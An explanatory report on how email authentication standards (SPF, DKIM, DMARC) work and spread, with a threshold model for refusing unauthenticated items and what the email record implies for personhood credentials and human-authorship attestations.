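# How fast opt-in authentication spreads: the record of email, and what it implies for proof of personhood and human authorship

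## What are email authentication, personhood credentials and human-authorship attestations?

Email authentication is a set of technical standards that let the owner of an internet domain, such as example.com, show which messages really come from it. The three main standards are SPF (Sender Policy Framework), DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) and DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance). All three are optional. Email was designed in the 1980s and ran for about two decades without them.

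Personhood credentials and human-authorship attestations are newer than email authentication and serve a different purpose. A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person, and usually a unique one, without revealing who that person is. A human-authorship attestation is a statement or signed record that a person, not an AI system, made a piece of content.

Any service that takes in messages, accounts or content from strangers needs a default, meaning a rule for handling items that carry no proof of origin. Email's original default was to accept such items. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) notes that any machine that puts mail into the system can use any domain name it wants, which is sometimes useful but is also a major obstacle to reducing spam. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker,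 Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) counts it among email's strengths that anyone can write to anyone else without an introduction, and DKIM was designed to preserve that.

When proof is optional, a forger can leave it off and still get through to a receiver that accepts everything. If the receiver starts to refuse, demote or flag anything without proof (a default change), it also penalizes honest senders who never set it up. The receiver therefore has to judge when missing proof has become a good enough reason to refuse. Email is the obvious place to look for an answer, because its largest mailbox providers have already started to require authentication for bulk mail.

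### One message from example.com

Suppose a shop owns example.com and emails a receipt to a customer from support@example.com. The message has two sender addresses. One is the envelope sender, which the shop's mail server gives to the receiving server when it connects. If delivery fails, the error notice goes to this address. The other is the From address inside the message, which the customer sees. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, trace email spoofing to this split, which lets an attacker put a trustworthy name in the visible address whatever the envelope contains. The two addresses also often differ for legitimate reasons. For example, almost all mailing lists put their own address on the envelope when they forward a message.

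SPF checks whether a server may send mail for the domain in the envelope sender. The shop publishes a line of text in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domain names. The line might read `v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all`, meaning that only the server at that numerical address may send mail for example.com. The receiving server takes the domain from the envelope sender, fetches the line and compares it with the address of the server that connected to it. The result is a pass if the addresses match and a fail if they don't. If the domain has no SPF record, the result is "none". An unsure owner can publish a softer record, under which an unlisted server is only "probably not" authorised. Kitterman doesn't specify what a receiver must do with any of these results.

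DKIM adds a signature to the message. *A Large-scale and Longitudinal Measurement Study of DKIM Deployment* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The shop generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one on its mail server and publishes the public one in the DNS under a name such as `s1._domainkey.example.com`. Here "s1" is a selector, a label that lets one domain keep several keys. When the receipt goes out, the server computes hashes (short fingerprints) of the body and of chosen header lines, signs them with the private key, and adds the signature, domain name and selector to the message. The receiving server uses the domain name and selector to find the public key, then uses that key to check the signature. If someone has altered the price in the receipt in transit, the check fails.

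No outside authority certifies the key, so domain owners in effect vouch for themselves. The signing domain also does not have to match the address that the customer sees. A newsletter company, for example, can validly sign its clients' mail with its own domain. Under the standard, the signer takes "some responsibility" for the message.

At this point the receiver may have verified one domain through SPF and another through DKIM, and the customer may be looking at a third. DMARC compares them with an alignment test. The receiver looks for a DMARC record for the domain in the visible From address, which for example.com would be at `_dmarc.example.com`. If it finds one, the message passes when at least one verified domain aligns with the visible domain. Under the usual "relaxed" setting, two names align if they belong to the same parent domain, so mail.example.com aligns with example.com. Under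 the "strict" setting they have to be identical. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), gives the example of a message with example.com in the From line, an SPF pass for mail.example.com and a DKIM signature from example.com. Both results align, although the message needs only one to pass.

DMARC needs only one of SPF and DKIM to pass for the domain in the From address, which helps because forwarding can make genuine mail fail one of them. Suppose the customer gave the shop an alumni address that forwards everything to a private mailbox. The receipt then arrives from the university's server, which is not on the shop's SPF list, so SPF fails, but the DKIM signature normally survives. A mailing list can make a genuine message fail DMARC altogether. If the list adds a footer, it breaks the author's DKIM signature,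 and because it also replaces the envelope sender, SPF can pass only for the list's own domain, which doesn't match the author's.

### A forged message on the same route

Suppose a fraudster wants to trick the shop's customers into revealing their card numbers. He owns another domain, example.net, and has set up SPF and DKIM for it correctly, as any domain owner can. He sends a message with an envelope sender and a DKIM signature from example.net, but puts support@example.com in the visible From line.

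SPF passes because his server is on his own list, and DKIM passes because the signature is good. A receiver that checked only those two results would see a well-authenticated message. But the message fails the alignment test, because neither result relates to example.com. The receiver's next step depends on the policy in the shop's DMARC record, which can be `p=none`, `p=quarantine` or `p=reject`.

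| The shop's DMARC record | The shop's stated view of mail that fails | What happens to the forged message |
|---|---|---|
| No record | None | DMARC does not apply. The receiver's ordinary spam filter decides, and the shop hears nothing. |
| `p=none` | No preference | The spam filter decides as before. The shop can ask for reports and learn of the forgery. |
| `p=quarantine` | Suspicious, though possibly genuine | A receiver that honours the policy puts it in the spam folder or marks it. |
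| `p=reject` | Not a valid use of the domain | A receiver that honours the policy refuses it during delivery, and the customer never sees it. |

A DMARC policy is a request, and the receiver decides whether to follow it. Länge and colleagues, who work from the 2015 version of DMARC and assume that receivers comply, conclude that `p=reject` stops this kind of attack. The 2026 standard, by Herr and Levine, however, forbids receivers to refuse a message solely because the domain has published `p=reject`. A receiver must weigh other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns, and if it has none, it must treat the message as though the policy were `p=quarantine`. This rule protects mailing lists and forwarders, whose legitimate mail can fail DMARC checks.

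Herr and Levine write that few receivers take such precautions and that their own advice is unlikely to change this. They also write that receivers frequently refuse list mail because of a `p=reject` policy. Mailing list software has adapted by rewriting the visible From address so that it aligns with the list's own domain. In practice, then, `p=reject` probably works more as the last row of the table describes than as the standard does, both for forgeries and for some legitimate mail.

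### When missing proof means something

Without a DMARC record, a receiver cannot tell why a message from example.com has no DKIM signature, as Länge and colleagues point out. A forger who lacks the private key may have sent it, or the shop may never have used DKIM. A broken signature is hardly more informative, because a relay may have altered the message innocently. Crocker and colleagues therefore tell receivers to treat a message with only bad signatures like one with no signature at all. They also advise against refusing mail merely because it is unsigned, since this would cause "severe interoperability problems". But they write that it is reasonable to treat unsigned mail as having no positive reputation, which leaves it to be judged on its other features.

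The missing signature would be evidence of forgery if the receiver knew that genuine mail from example.com always carried one. A DMARC record comes close to providing that knowledge. By publishing `p=reject`, the shop declares that its real messages pass the alignment test, so a message that fails is, by the shop's own account, not genuine. With `p=none`, a failure is much weaker evidence, because the shop may still be checking its reports for a forgotten server or an outside supplier that sends real mail in its name without authenticating it.

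However, a DMARC policy covers only the mail of the domain that published it. Herr and Levine list the treatment of mail from domains with no DMARC record as out of scope. DMARC therefore lets receivers begin to distrust unauthenticated mail one domain at a time, with each owner's consent. Refusing mail from domains with no DMARC record is a larger step. No domain owner can take it for a receiver, and it depends on how much legitimate mail is already authenticated.

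### Dates

Industry work on these methods goes back to about 2004. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the first DKIM specification in May 2007 and the current one in September 2011. It published the current SPF standard in April 2014, replacing an earlier version.

A group of companies developed DMARC. Dawes (2012), in *Landing another blow against email phishing*, announced it on Google's behalf in January 2012, after the group had worked on it for almost two years, and named Gmail, Facebook, LinkedIn and PayPal as active users. The IETF published a description in March 2015, but only as an informational document. DMARC joined the IETF's standards track on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), a notice from the DMARC group. That was fourteen years after the announcement and more than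 two years after Google and Yahoo began requiring DMARC of bulk senders, so formal approval can't have been what persuaded most of its users to adopt it.

### Proof of a person, and proof of a person's work

Email authentication identifies a domain, but it doesn't show whether a company, a person or a program is using it. Personhood credentials are meant to show that a person is behind an account. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) worry that AI systems are becoming harder to tell from people online and cheaper to run in large numbers. They propose that an issuer give each eligible person at most one credential, which the holder would use under a separate pseudonym at every service. In one of their examples, a state offers a credential to everyone who has a tax identification number. An anonymous forum could then allow one verified account per credential. The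 forum would learn only that the account holder is a person, and if it banned her, she could not open a second account with the same credential. The proposal relies on the paper's claim that AI systems cannot pass for people in the physical world, where an issuer can ask applicants to appear, or break modern cryptography.

A human-authorship attestation applies to a work rather than an account. In a simple case, a novelist signs a declaration that she wrote her book without a text generator, and her publisher prints the declaration on the cover. More technical versions attach a signed record to a file. Some of these records are provenance metadata, signed data about the device or software that made and edited the file. This data can support a claim of human authorship, though it describes the tools rather than the author.

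The three kinds of proof are narrow in scope. A DMARC pass means that a domain, such as example.com, authorised the use of its name on a message. It doesn't show which employee wrote the message, because DMARC doesn't check the part of the address before the @ sign. A personhood credential means that a person holds the account, but that person may still paste in text from a chatbot. A human-authorship attestation is someone's statement that a person made the content. If it is digitally signed, a reader can check who signed it and whether the content has changed since, but must still take the signer's word that a person made it.

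None of these systems shows that a sender or writer is honest. If the fraudster had put his own domain, example.net, in the visible From line, his message would have passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Herr and Levine say that a pass carries no judgement about the message or the domain owner, and they leave receivers free to refuse mail that passes. They also say that DMARC cannot directly stop lookalike domains or false names displayed beside the address. Similarly, a real person with a valid credential can run a scam, and a review written entirely by a human can be false. The receiver gains a stable identity to which it can attach a reputation or, with personhood credentials, a limit on how many accounts one person can open.

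The comparison with email is also weaker when proof is missing. The shop can use DMARC to publish a policy for unauthenticated messages from example.com because it owns the name. A newspaper could similarly announce that it signs everything it publishes. But nobody owns the category of "people" or "human writing", so nobody can declare that all genuine items in it carry proof. Unless a forum makes its own rule, it has no more guidance on how to treat an account without a credential than a mail server had for an unsigned message before DMARC.

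### How to count adoption

Publication means that a domain has any DMARC record, including one with `p=none`, while enforcement requires `p=quarantine` or `p=reject`. Länge and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Kondo and colleagues in which about half of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record, but fewer than 20% had an "effective" one, which they take to mean quarantine or reject. The smaller figure may slightly overstate enforcement, depending on how subdomains are treated. A domain can set `p=reject` for itself but `sp=none` for its subdomains, which lets a forger write as john.doe@support.example.com. Herr and Levine count a domain as enforcing DMARC only if its subdomains also have a policy stronger than `p=none`.

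Both of those figures are shares of domains, regardless of how much mail each domain sends. Coverage is the share of legitimate traffic that carries valid authentication, and it can be very different because a few senders account for much of the mail. Dawes reported at DMARC's launch in January 2012 that roughly 15% of the non-spam messages in Gmail already came from domains that DMARC protected. Surveys of domains put adoption below 5% until 2019, according to Länge and colleagues. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since one is Google's count of its own mail and the other comes from various samples of domains. Still, a few large companies could clearly change coverage a lot while barely changing domain share.

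Domain share is easier to measure than coverage. Anyone can query the DNS for a DMARC record, which always sits at a predictable name. DKIM is harder to count by domain because the public key sits under a selector that an outsider has to guess. Wang and colleagues tried the 40 most common selectors on a list of the million most popular domains and found DKIM on at least 28.1% of them, not counting domains that use only less common selectors. Measuring coverage requires access to the messages, which few organisations besides mailbox providers have. Most published adoption figures are therefore domain shares, although a provider deciding whether to refuse unauthenticated mail needs to know coverage.

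## How much coverage is needed before unauthenticated items can be refused?

A mailbox provider that starts to refuse unauthenticated mail keeps out some abusive messages and loses some genuine ones. A forum that turns away accounts without a personhood credential makes the same exchange. Whether it is worth making depends on five quantities:

- *b*, the share of all incoming items that are abusive
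- *a*, attacker adoption, the share of abusive items that carry valid authentication
- *c*, coverage, the share of legitimate items that carry valid authentication
- *H*, the harm that one abusive item does if it gets in
- *F*, the cost of refusing one legitimate item

Refusal affects only the items that lack authentication. Abusive items of this kind make up a share `b(1 − a)` of all traffic, and legitimate ones make up `(1 − b)(1 − c)`. Refusal therefore pays when

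`b(1 − a)H > (1 − b)(1 − c)F`

Solving for *c* gives the threshold, the coverage above which refusing everything unauthenticated does more good than harm:

`c* = 1 − [b(1 − a) / (1 − b)] × (H / F)`

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves. Suppose 45% of incoming messages are abusive, half of the abusive messages carry valid authentication, and losing a genuine message is ten times as bad as admitting an abusive one.

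Out of 1,000 messages, 450 are then abusive, and 225 of those lack authentication. Refusing those 225 prevents 225 units of harm, which equals the harm from losing 22.5 genuine messages at ten units each. The other 550 messages are genuine, so refusal does more good than harm only if fewer than 4.1% of them lack authentication. Coverage of genuine messages must therefore exceed about 96%.

If attackers authenticate 89% of their messages instead of half, only about 50 abusive messages still lack authentication. Blocking those justifies losing about five genuine messages, or 0.9% of the 550, so the threshold rises to about 99%.

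A provider whose attackers mostly authenticate needs nearly perfect coverage before refusal does more good than harm, and even then it gains little. If every genuine message were authenticated, refusal would stop 225 of the 450 abusive messages when half of attackers authenticate, but only about 50 when 89% do. At 99.5% coverage, after subtracting the harm from losing genuine messages, refusal prevents about 198 units of harm in the first case and 22 in the second.

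The threshold is also very sensitive to how much worse one error is than the other. The table shows the coverage at which refusal becomes worthwhile, still assuming that 45% of traffic is abusive.

| Cost of losing a genuine item, compared with admitting an abusive one | No attackers authenticate | Half do | 89% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18% | 59% | 91% |
| 10 times as high | 92% | 96% | 99.1% |
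| 100 times as high | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

A ratio of ten is probably too low for personal mail, where the choice may be between losing a job offer and seeing one more advertisement. It may be too high for a phishing message that empties a bank account. A provider has to choose an average, and two reasonable providers could choose averages that differ by a factor of ten.

The value of *b* should be the abusive share of the mail that would otherwise reach the inbox, because mailbox providers already run spam filters and gain nothing by refusing a message that the filter would have caught. If that share is 5%, with half of the attackers authenticating and a cost ratio of ten, the threshold is 99.7%. Good filters therefore make it harder to justify refusing unauthenticated mail. A service with no reliable way to spot AI-run accounts has more to gain from asking for a credential.

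### How much evidence a missing credential provides

A missing credential is evidence of abuse only if legitimate items carry the credential more often than abusive ones do. When a credential is new, this evidence is very weak. Suppose that 45% of all items are abusive, and that 1% of legitimate items carry the credential and no abusive ones do. Then 45.2% of the items without it are abusive. If 15% of legitimate items carried it, roughly the coverage Google reported for DMARC in Gmail in 2012, that share would rise only to 49%. If refusing a legitimate item does ten times as much harm as accepting an abusive one, the share has to reach about 91% before refusal is worthwhile.

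If attackers adopt authentication faster than honest users, an item without proof is less likely to be abusive than the average item. With 1% coverage and half of attackers authenticating, only 29% of unauthenticated items are abusive.

A valid credential can be informative long before a missing one is. Suppose that 45% of a forum's accounts are abusive, and that 1% of legitimate accounts hold a personhood credential but only 0.1% of abusive accounts do. An account with the credential then has about an 8% chance of being abusive. The forum could sensibly give credential holders some advantage, such as skipping a waiting period, many years before it could sensibly refuse everyone else. But the advantage would also attract attackers, and the credential would become less informative as they acquired it.

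None of these calculations uses domain share. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 legitimate messages from 100 domains. Five large domains send 900 of them, and the other 95 send 100. If only the five large domains authenticate, domain share is 5% and coverage is 90%, so refusing unauthenticated mail would lose 100 legitimate messages. If only the 95 small domains authenticate, domain share is 95% and coverage is 10%, so the same policy would lose 900.

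Coverage doesn't show whose mail would be lost, which a provider might care about. In the first case, the 100 lost messages are all the mail that 95 domains sent. If those domains belong to clinics and schools, losing each message may do much more harm than losing an average one. The last few percent of unauthenticated traffic could therefore be the most harmful to refuse.

### Ways to act sooner

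A provider can apply the rule to one class of sender. Suppose coverage is 97% among high-volume senders and 80% among everyone else, with the other assumptions as in the first example. Refusal is then worthwhile for high-volume senders but not for the rest. Google and Yahoo did this by starting with bulk senders. A provider can recognise bulk mail by counting messages, whether or not they are authenticated, although an attacker can try to stay under the limit. The smallest class is a single domain that has published `p=reject`, where coverage should be close to 100%.

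Demoting an item instead of refusing it also lowers the threshold, if it reduces the harm from mistakes by a larger proportion than it reduces the protection. A genuine message in the spam folder is a nuisance, but the recipient can still find it. If demoting a genuine message does a tenth as much harm as refusing it, and demoting an abusive message still prevents 80% of the harm, the threshold in the first example falls from 96% to about 67%.

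Announcing a refusal deadline in advance can raise coverage. The formula treats *c* as fixed, but senders who expect refusal have a reason to set up authentication first, and those who miss the deadline can learn from an error message what to fix. A large provider can therefore announce a mandate while coverage is still below the threshold if it expects the announcement to raise coverage enough. Attackers read the same announcement, so *a* may rise too.

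In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, written for the Internet Architecture Board (a technical advisory body for the internet), Thaler (2017) recommends stating in advance what must happen before each phase of a transition begins. The trigger can be a date, such as 12 June 2009, when analogue television broadcasts ended in the United States, or use of the old method falling below a set level. A level fits the formula better, since refusal is worthwhile only when little legitimate traffic is left unauthenticated, but a date gives senders a firmer reason to act.

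If a provider changes its default alone and loses genuine mail that a rival still delivers, its customers may leave. Thaler suggests that an outside organisation can help by getting competitors to make the change in the same period, and credits the Internet Society with doing so for World IPv6 Launch, an event to promote a newer version of the Internet Protocol.

### Why anyone adopts below the threshold

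Until a provider makes one of these moves, unauthenticated mail still gets through, so senders have little reason to authenticate and coverage stays low. Ozment and Schechter modelled this problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), before DKIM was a standard. In their model, each user pays a fixed cost to adopt a security technology and gets a benefit that grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as others adopt it. Users can wait, so each adopts only when the benefit exceeds the cost. If the first adopter would lose by adopting, nobody adopts, even when a group would gain if all its members adopted together.

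A receiver who can't tell adopters of authentication from non-adopters must either accept all unsigned messages, which loses the main benefit, or reject them all, which cuts off everyone who hasn't adopted. Ozment and Schechter place the tipping point where the benefit of authentication outweighs both the ordinary burden of adopting and the loss of contact with non-adopters. The threshold formula compares much the same things, but their model leaves out adoption by attackers. They assume that a recipient can use a verified message with confidence. That is reasonable for forgery, which was their concern, but a spammer can authenticate mail from a domain he owns.

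They list several ways out of the trap. An authority can require everyone to adopt the technology, or only enough users to reach the tipping point. Designers can bundle it with something people already want, or governments can subsidise it. A group can agree to adopt it together, or a large organisation can adopt it for internal use, as companies did when they bought fax machines to connect their own offices.

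These methods don't always spread adoption beyond the group that started it. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, but by 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone. Companies used IPsec, a general protocol for securing internet traffic, to connect staff to their own networks, but this did little to spread it elsewhere because it brought no benefit outside each company.

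Ozment and Schechter also propose a way to remove the extra obstacle that authentication faces. A domain would publish a signed statement in the DNS that it authenticates its messages. Receivers could then reject unauthenticated messages from that domain and still accept them from domains without such a statement. DMARC policies, which appeared six years later, serve much the same purpose, but a domain owner still has to decide that publishing one is worthwhile.

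Here the distribution of burdens and benefits matters more than their total. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, conclude from a set of case studies that the two most important factors in early success are meeting a real need and giving early adopters some benefit before the rest of the internet joins. Adoption is easiest when the people who do the work also gain the most. Protocols that are a net loss until others join can succeed too, but the first adopters risk losing their investment. Thaler adds that the natural incentive in such cases is often to delay.

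SSH, a tool for securely controlling a remote computer, avoided most of these problems when it replaced telnet, an older tool without its protections. Rosasco and Larochelle, in *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, found that the need for other people to adopt it was not a significant obstacle, and that SSH matched telnet's functions and was easier to use. An organisation that switched its own servers and staff got nearly the full benefit at once. Technical quality seems to have mattered less. Thaler and Aboba rate the first version's design as only fair, and anyone who could intercept a connection could attack that version.

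How much a sender gains from adopting email authentication early depends on how often it is impersonated. A bank whose name appears on forged mail every day gains as soon as one large mailbox provider starts checking, because that provider may serve many of its customers. DMARC's early users, such as PayPal, fit this pattern. A plumber whom nobody impersonates gains almost nothing until providers begin to treat unauthenticated mail worse. Voluntary adoption should therefore start with large, frequently forged senders and raise coverage quickly, then slow down well before coverage is high enough for providers to refuse unauthenticated mail.

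Personhood credentials start from a weaker position. A credential is useless to its holder until some service asks for it or rewards it, and a service has little reason to do either while few people hold one. Early adopters would need a separate benefit. Thaler gives the example of Bitcoin, which offered extra rewards to people who joined early.

Thaler notes that while an old and a new protocol are both available, attackers can choose the weaker one, and the old one may spread further.

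### Could silence become suspect without a mandate?

An argument from economics suggests that voluntary disclosure can change the default by itself. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Buyers always assume the worst that is consistent with his statement, so his best choice is to disclose the exact number.

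In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds with full disclosure. Economists call this unraveling, because each seller with better-than-average goods has a reason to leave the silent group, which makes the remaining group look worse. If the argument holds for email or online accounts, everyone who can prove a good origin will do so, and receivers will then distrust the rest without any mandate.

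But this depends on receivers knowing that the silent party has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect check the claim "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information about their firms. As *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises the result, disclosure remains partial if some sellers don't know their own quality, because low-quality sellers hide among them.

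The apple example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose every number of apples from zero to 100 is equally likely, and a share *p* of sellers can't count their apples and so say nothing. In equilibrium, a silent box is worth `100 × √p / (1 + √p)` apples to a buyer, and any seller who has counted fewer than that also keeps quiet. If 1% of sellers can't count, a silent box is worth about 9 apples instead of none. If 10% can't, it is worth about 24, and if 90% can't, it is worth about 49, close to the average of 50. Honest senders who have never set up DKIM, and honest people with no personhood credential, are like the sellers who can't count. While they are the great majority, silence is little reason for suspicion, and unraveling can't get far.

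The burden of authenticating has a similar effect. Grossman assumes that disclosing information and checking it take practically no money or effort. A receiver can check a DKIM signature with very little computation, but a company with a dozen forgotten mail servers may need months to find them all before it can publish `p=reject`. A personhood credential might require a visit to an office and some trust in the issuer. People who find getting the credential more trouble than being under suspicion will go without it, even if they have nothing to hide, and a sensible receiver will allow for them.

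Even when proof is easy to provide and verify, it has to concern the quality that the receiver cares about. A spammer can pass DMARC for his own domain, so unraveling couldn't separate honest senders from dishonest ones. It could at most make receivers suspect that mail without proof is forged.

Claims of human authorship are also hard to verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "A person wrote this" is much closer to the doctor's claim. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of voluntary disclosure in social media feeds, reports that one creator selected "audio cleanup" as the technique for three posts that contained only images. Other records listed inconsistent techniques, prompts and sources. The study warns that a completed form can look transparent without coherently explaining how someone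 made the work, though it doesn't treat these errors as proof of deception. An uploader could also truthfully disclose a small edit to an image while concealing that the whole image was AI-generated.

Grossman offers a substitute for cases where nobody can verify quality directly. A carmaker can't easily prove that its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, which would be expensive for a maker of bad cars. A publisher could similarly offer refunds if a book turned out to be machine-written. This would work only if buyers could reliably find out later, and no event like a breakdown would show them that a machine wrote the book.

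Labels on AI-made content rely on creators to disclose something that may count against them. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that requires these labels but detects violations imperfectly. Viewers in the model value labelled work less and penalise creators who are caught hiding their use of AI. Requiring disclosure is the platform's best policy only when AI content is valuable but not dominant and the cost savings are substantial but not overwhelming. Because labelling reduces creators' credibility, some have a reason not to do it, so the absence of a label is weak evidence that a person made the item.

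Finally, unraveling depends on receivers inferring that silence hides something unfavourable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game between senders with private information and receivers who had to guess it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Mailbox providers get plenty of feedback, because users report spam and complain about lost messages. People reading an unlabelled article online rarely find out whether a person wrote it, so they have little chance to learn how suspicious to be.

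## How fast did DKIM and DMARC spread?

Authentication spread quickly by share of mail but slowly by share of domains. In December 2013, six and a half years after the first DKIM specification, 76.9% of the legitimate mail reaching Gmail carried a DKIM signature. In May 2023, more than eleven years after DMARC's launch, only 22.6% of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record.

### Coverage

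Google's *Internet-wide efforts to fight email phishing are working* (2013, updated February 2016) reports that in a little over two years, the share of non-spam messages to Gmail from senders using SPF, DKIM or both rose from 91.4% in 2013 to 97.4% in 2016. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (2015), by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues from two American universities and Google, reports that Gmail could validate 94% of incoming mail in April 2015.

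More recent figures come from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that scans tens of millions of messages a day for its customers. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) compiles them by quarter. They do not continue Gmail's series, because Cloudflare's customers are different and its sample includes abusive mail.

| Date | Mail sampled | SPF or DKIM | DKIM | SPF | From a domain with a DMARC record | Source |
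|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Gmail, non-spam | – | – | – | about 15% | Dawes |
| December 2013 | Gmail, non-spam | 91.4% | 76.9% | 89.1% | – | Google |
| April 2015 | Gmail, non-spam | 94% | 83% | 92% | – | Durumeric and colleagues |
| February 2016 | Gmail, non-spam | 97.4% | 86.8% | 95.3% | – | Google |
| July–September 2025 | Cloudflare's customers, abusive mail included | – | 88.4% | 78.3% | 93.5% | TechnologyChecker |
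| July–September 2026 | Cloudflare's customers, abusive mail included | – | 90.3% | 80.9% | 94.7% | TechnologyChecker |

The last two figures in the DMARC column are 100% minus the share of mail from domains with no DMARC policy, which was 6.5% in 2025 and 5.3% in 2026. SPF passed on a much smaller share of Cloudflare's sample than of Gmail's 2016 sample, probably more because the samples differ than because the use of SPF declined.

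Cloudflare's figures still put a rough lower limit on how much legitimate mail was covered. In the third quarter of 2026 it classed 10.7% of messages as malicious, 15.4% as spoofed and 4.5% as spam. These groups may overlap, so at most 30.6% of the sample was abusive and at least 69.4% was legitimate. Even if all of the 9.7% of messages that didn't pass DKIM were legitimate, at least 86% of legitimate mail passed. By the same reasoning, at most 7.6% of legitimate mail came from domains without a DMARC policy. Both limits depend on Cloudflare classifying the mail correctly.

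They may also not hold for other mail. DMARCPulse, a vendor, cites a different Cloudflare analysis, in which nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed DMARC. In the 2026 quarterly sample, 5.5% failed and another 5.3% had no policy to check. The two samples can't be the same kind of mail, so neither failure rate can be assumed to hold for email in general.

Gmail's 97.4% is above the 96% threshold in the worked example, in which half of attackers authenticate. Yet Google waited until February 2024 to require authentication from bulk senders. One possible reason is that the threshold rises to about 99% if most attackers authenticate. Another is that the unauthenticated 2.6% of legitimate mail was still a very large number of messages, many of them perhaps from small organisations.

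The 97.4% also sets a low bar for proof, because the authenticated domain doesn't have to align with the visible From address. An SPF pass can be weak evidence even that the mail came from the domain it names. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) found in a 2023 scan that 34.7% of domains with SPF allowed more than 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail. Often these domains authorise the whole network of a large provider, which they share with many other customers.

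### Domain share

Most surveys of DMARC look up records for the domains in a published ranking of popular websites. Researchers long used Alexa's list of the top million, and many now use Tranco, which combines several rankings. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018) scanned the Alexa list in 2017, and *The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication* (Tatang, Zettl and Holz, 2021) did so nearly every month from December 2018 to May 2020. *You've Got Report* (Ashiq, Li and colleagues) instead checked every registered domain under four endings, including .com.

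EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) has the highest recent figures. The figures for Red Sift and DMARCguard come from a comparison by DMARCguard's Azad (2026). All three companies sell DMARC services and so have a commercial interest in the subject, although anyone can check a DMARC record.

| Date | Domains counted | With a DMARC record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Alexa top million | 0.5% | Czybik and colleagues, citing an earlier scan |
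| January 2015 | Alexa top million | 0.97% | Tatang and colleagues, citing an earlier scan |
| October 2017 | Alexa top million | 4.6% | Hu and Wang |
| December 2018 | Alexa top million | 7.2% | Tatang and colleagues |
| May 2020 | Alexa top million | 11.5% | Tatang and colleagues |
| Probably early 2021 | Alexa top million | 11.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| January 2023 | 75.6 million .com domains with mail servers | 6.6% | Ashiq and colleagues |
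| May 2023 | Tranco top million | 22.6% | Czybik and colleagues |
| January–May 2023 | 12.8 million Tranco domains | 13.6% | Czybik and colleagues |
| 2023 | 1.8 million domains with the most visitors | 29.1% | EasyDMARC (vendor) |
| 2025 | 1.8 million domains with the most visitors | 47.7% | EasyDMARC (vendor) |
| December 2025 | 73.3 million domains from a broad crawl | 14.9% | Red Sift (vendor), in Azad |
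| February 2026 | 5.5 million Tranco domains | 30.4% | DMARCguard (vendor), in Azad |
| Early 2026 | 1.8 million domains with the most visitors | 52.1% | EasyDMARC (vendor) |

Länge and colleagues write that adoption stayed below 5% until 2019. This fits the scans up to 2017, but Tatang's team had already found 7.2% adoption by December 2018.

The date for Wang and colleagues' DMARC figure of 11.9% is an estimate. They published it in August 2022, and later surveys list it under that year. But their DNS logs end in November 2020 and they repeated their search for DKIM keys in February 2021, so they probably scanned for DMARC around then. Dating the figure to 2022 makes DMARC adoption appear to stall for two years and then suddenly double.

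### How the list changes the answer

The table's figures for 2023 alone range from 6.6% to 29.1%. Much of this variation arises because owners of well-known domains adopt authentication more often. Within the 2023 Tranco scan alone, 22.6% of the top million domains had DMARC, which implies about 12.8% for the other 11.8 million.

SPF was also more common on more popular domains. Tatang and colleagues found it on an average of 88 of Alexa's top 100 domains, 74% of the top 1,000, 62% of the top 10,000 and about half of the top million. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found it on 31.4% of 251 million domains.

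The vendors' 2026 figures fit this pattern too. EasyDMARC counted 937,931 domains with DMARC among its 1.8 million, while DMARCguard counted 1,670,975 among 5.5 million. If DMARCguard's list included every domain on EasyDMARC's, about 20% of the other 3.7 million would have DMARC. Red Sift's 14.9% comes from an even larger group that includes many more obscure sites. EasyDMARC also found DMARC records at 475 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

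Popularity can't explain all the differences between these figures, because EasyDMARC's 2023 figure for 1.8 million domains is higher than Czybik's for one million in the same year. The companies behind the lists rank sites differently, and a scan later in the year would also find more records.

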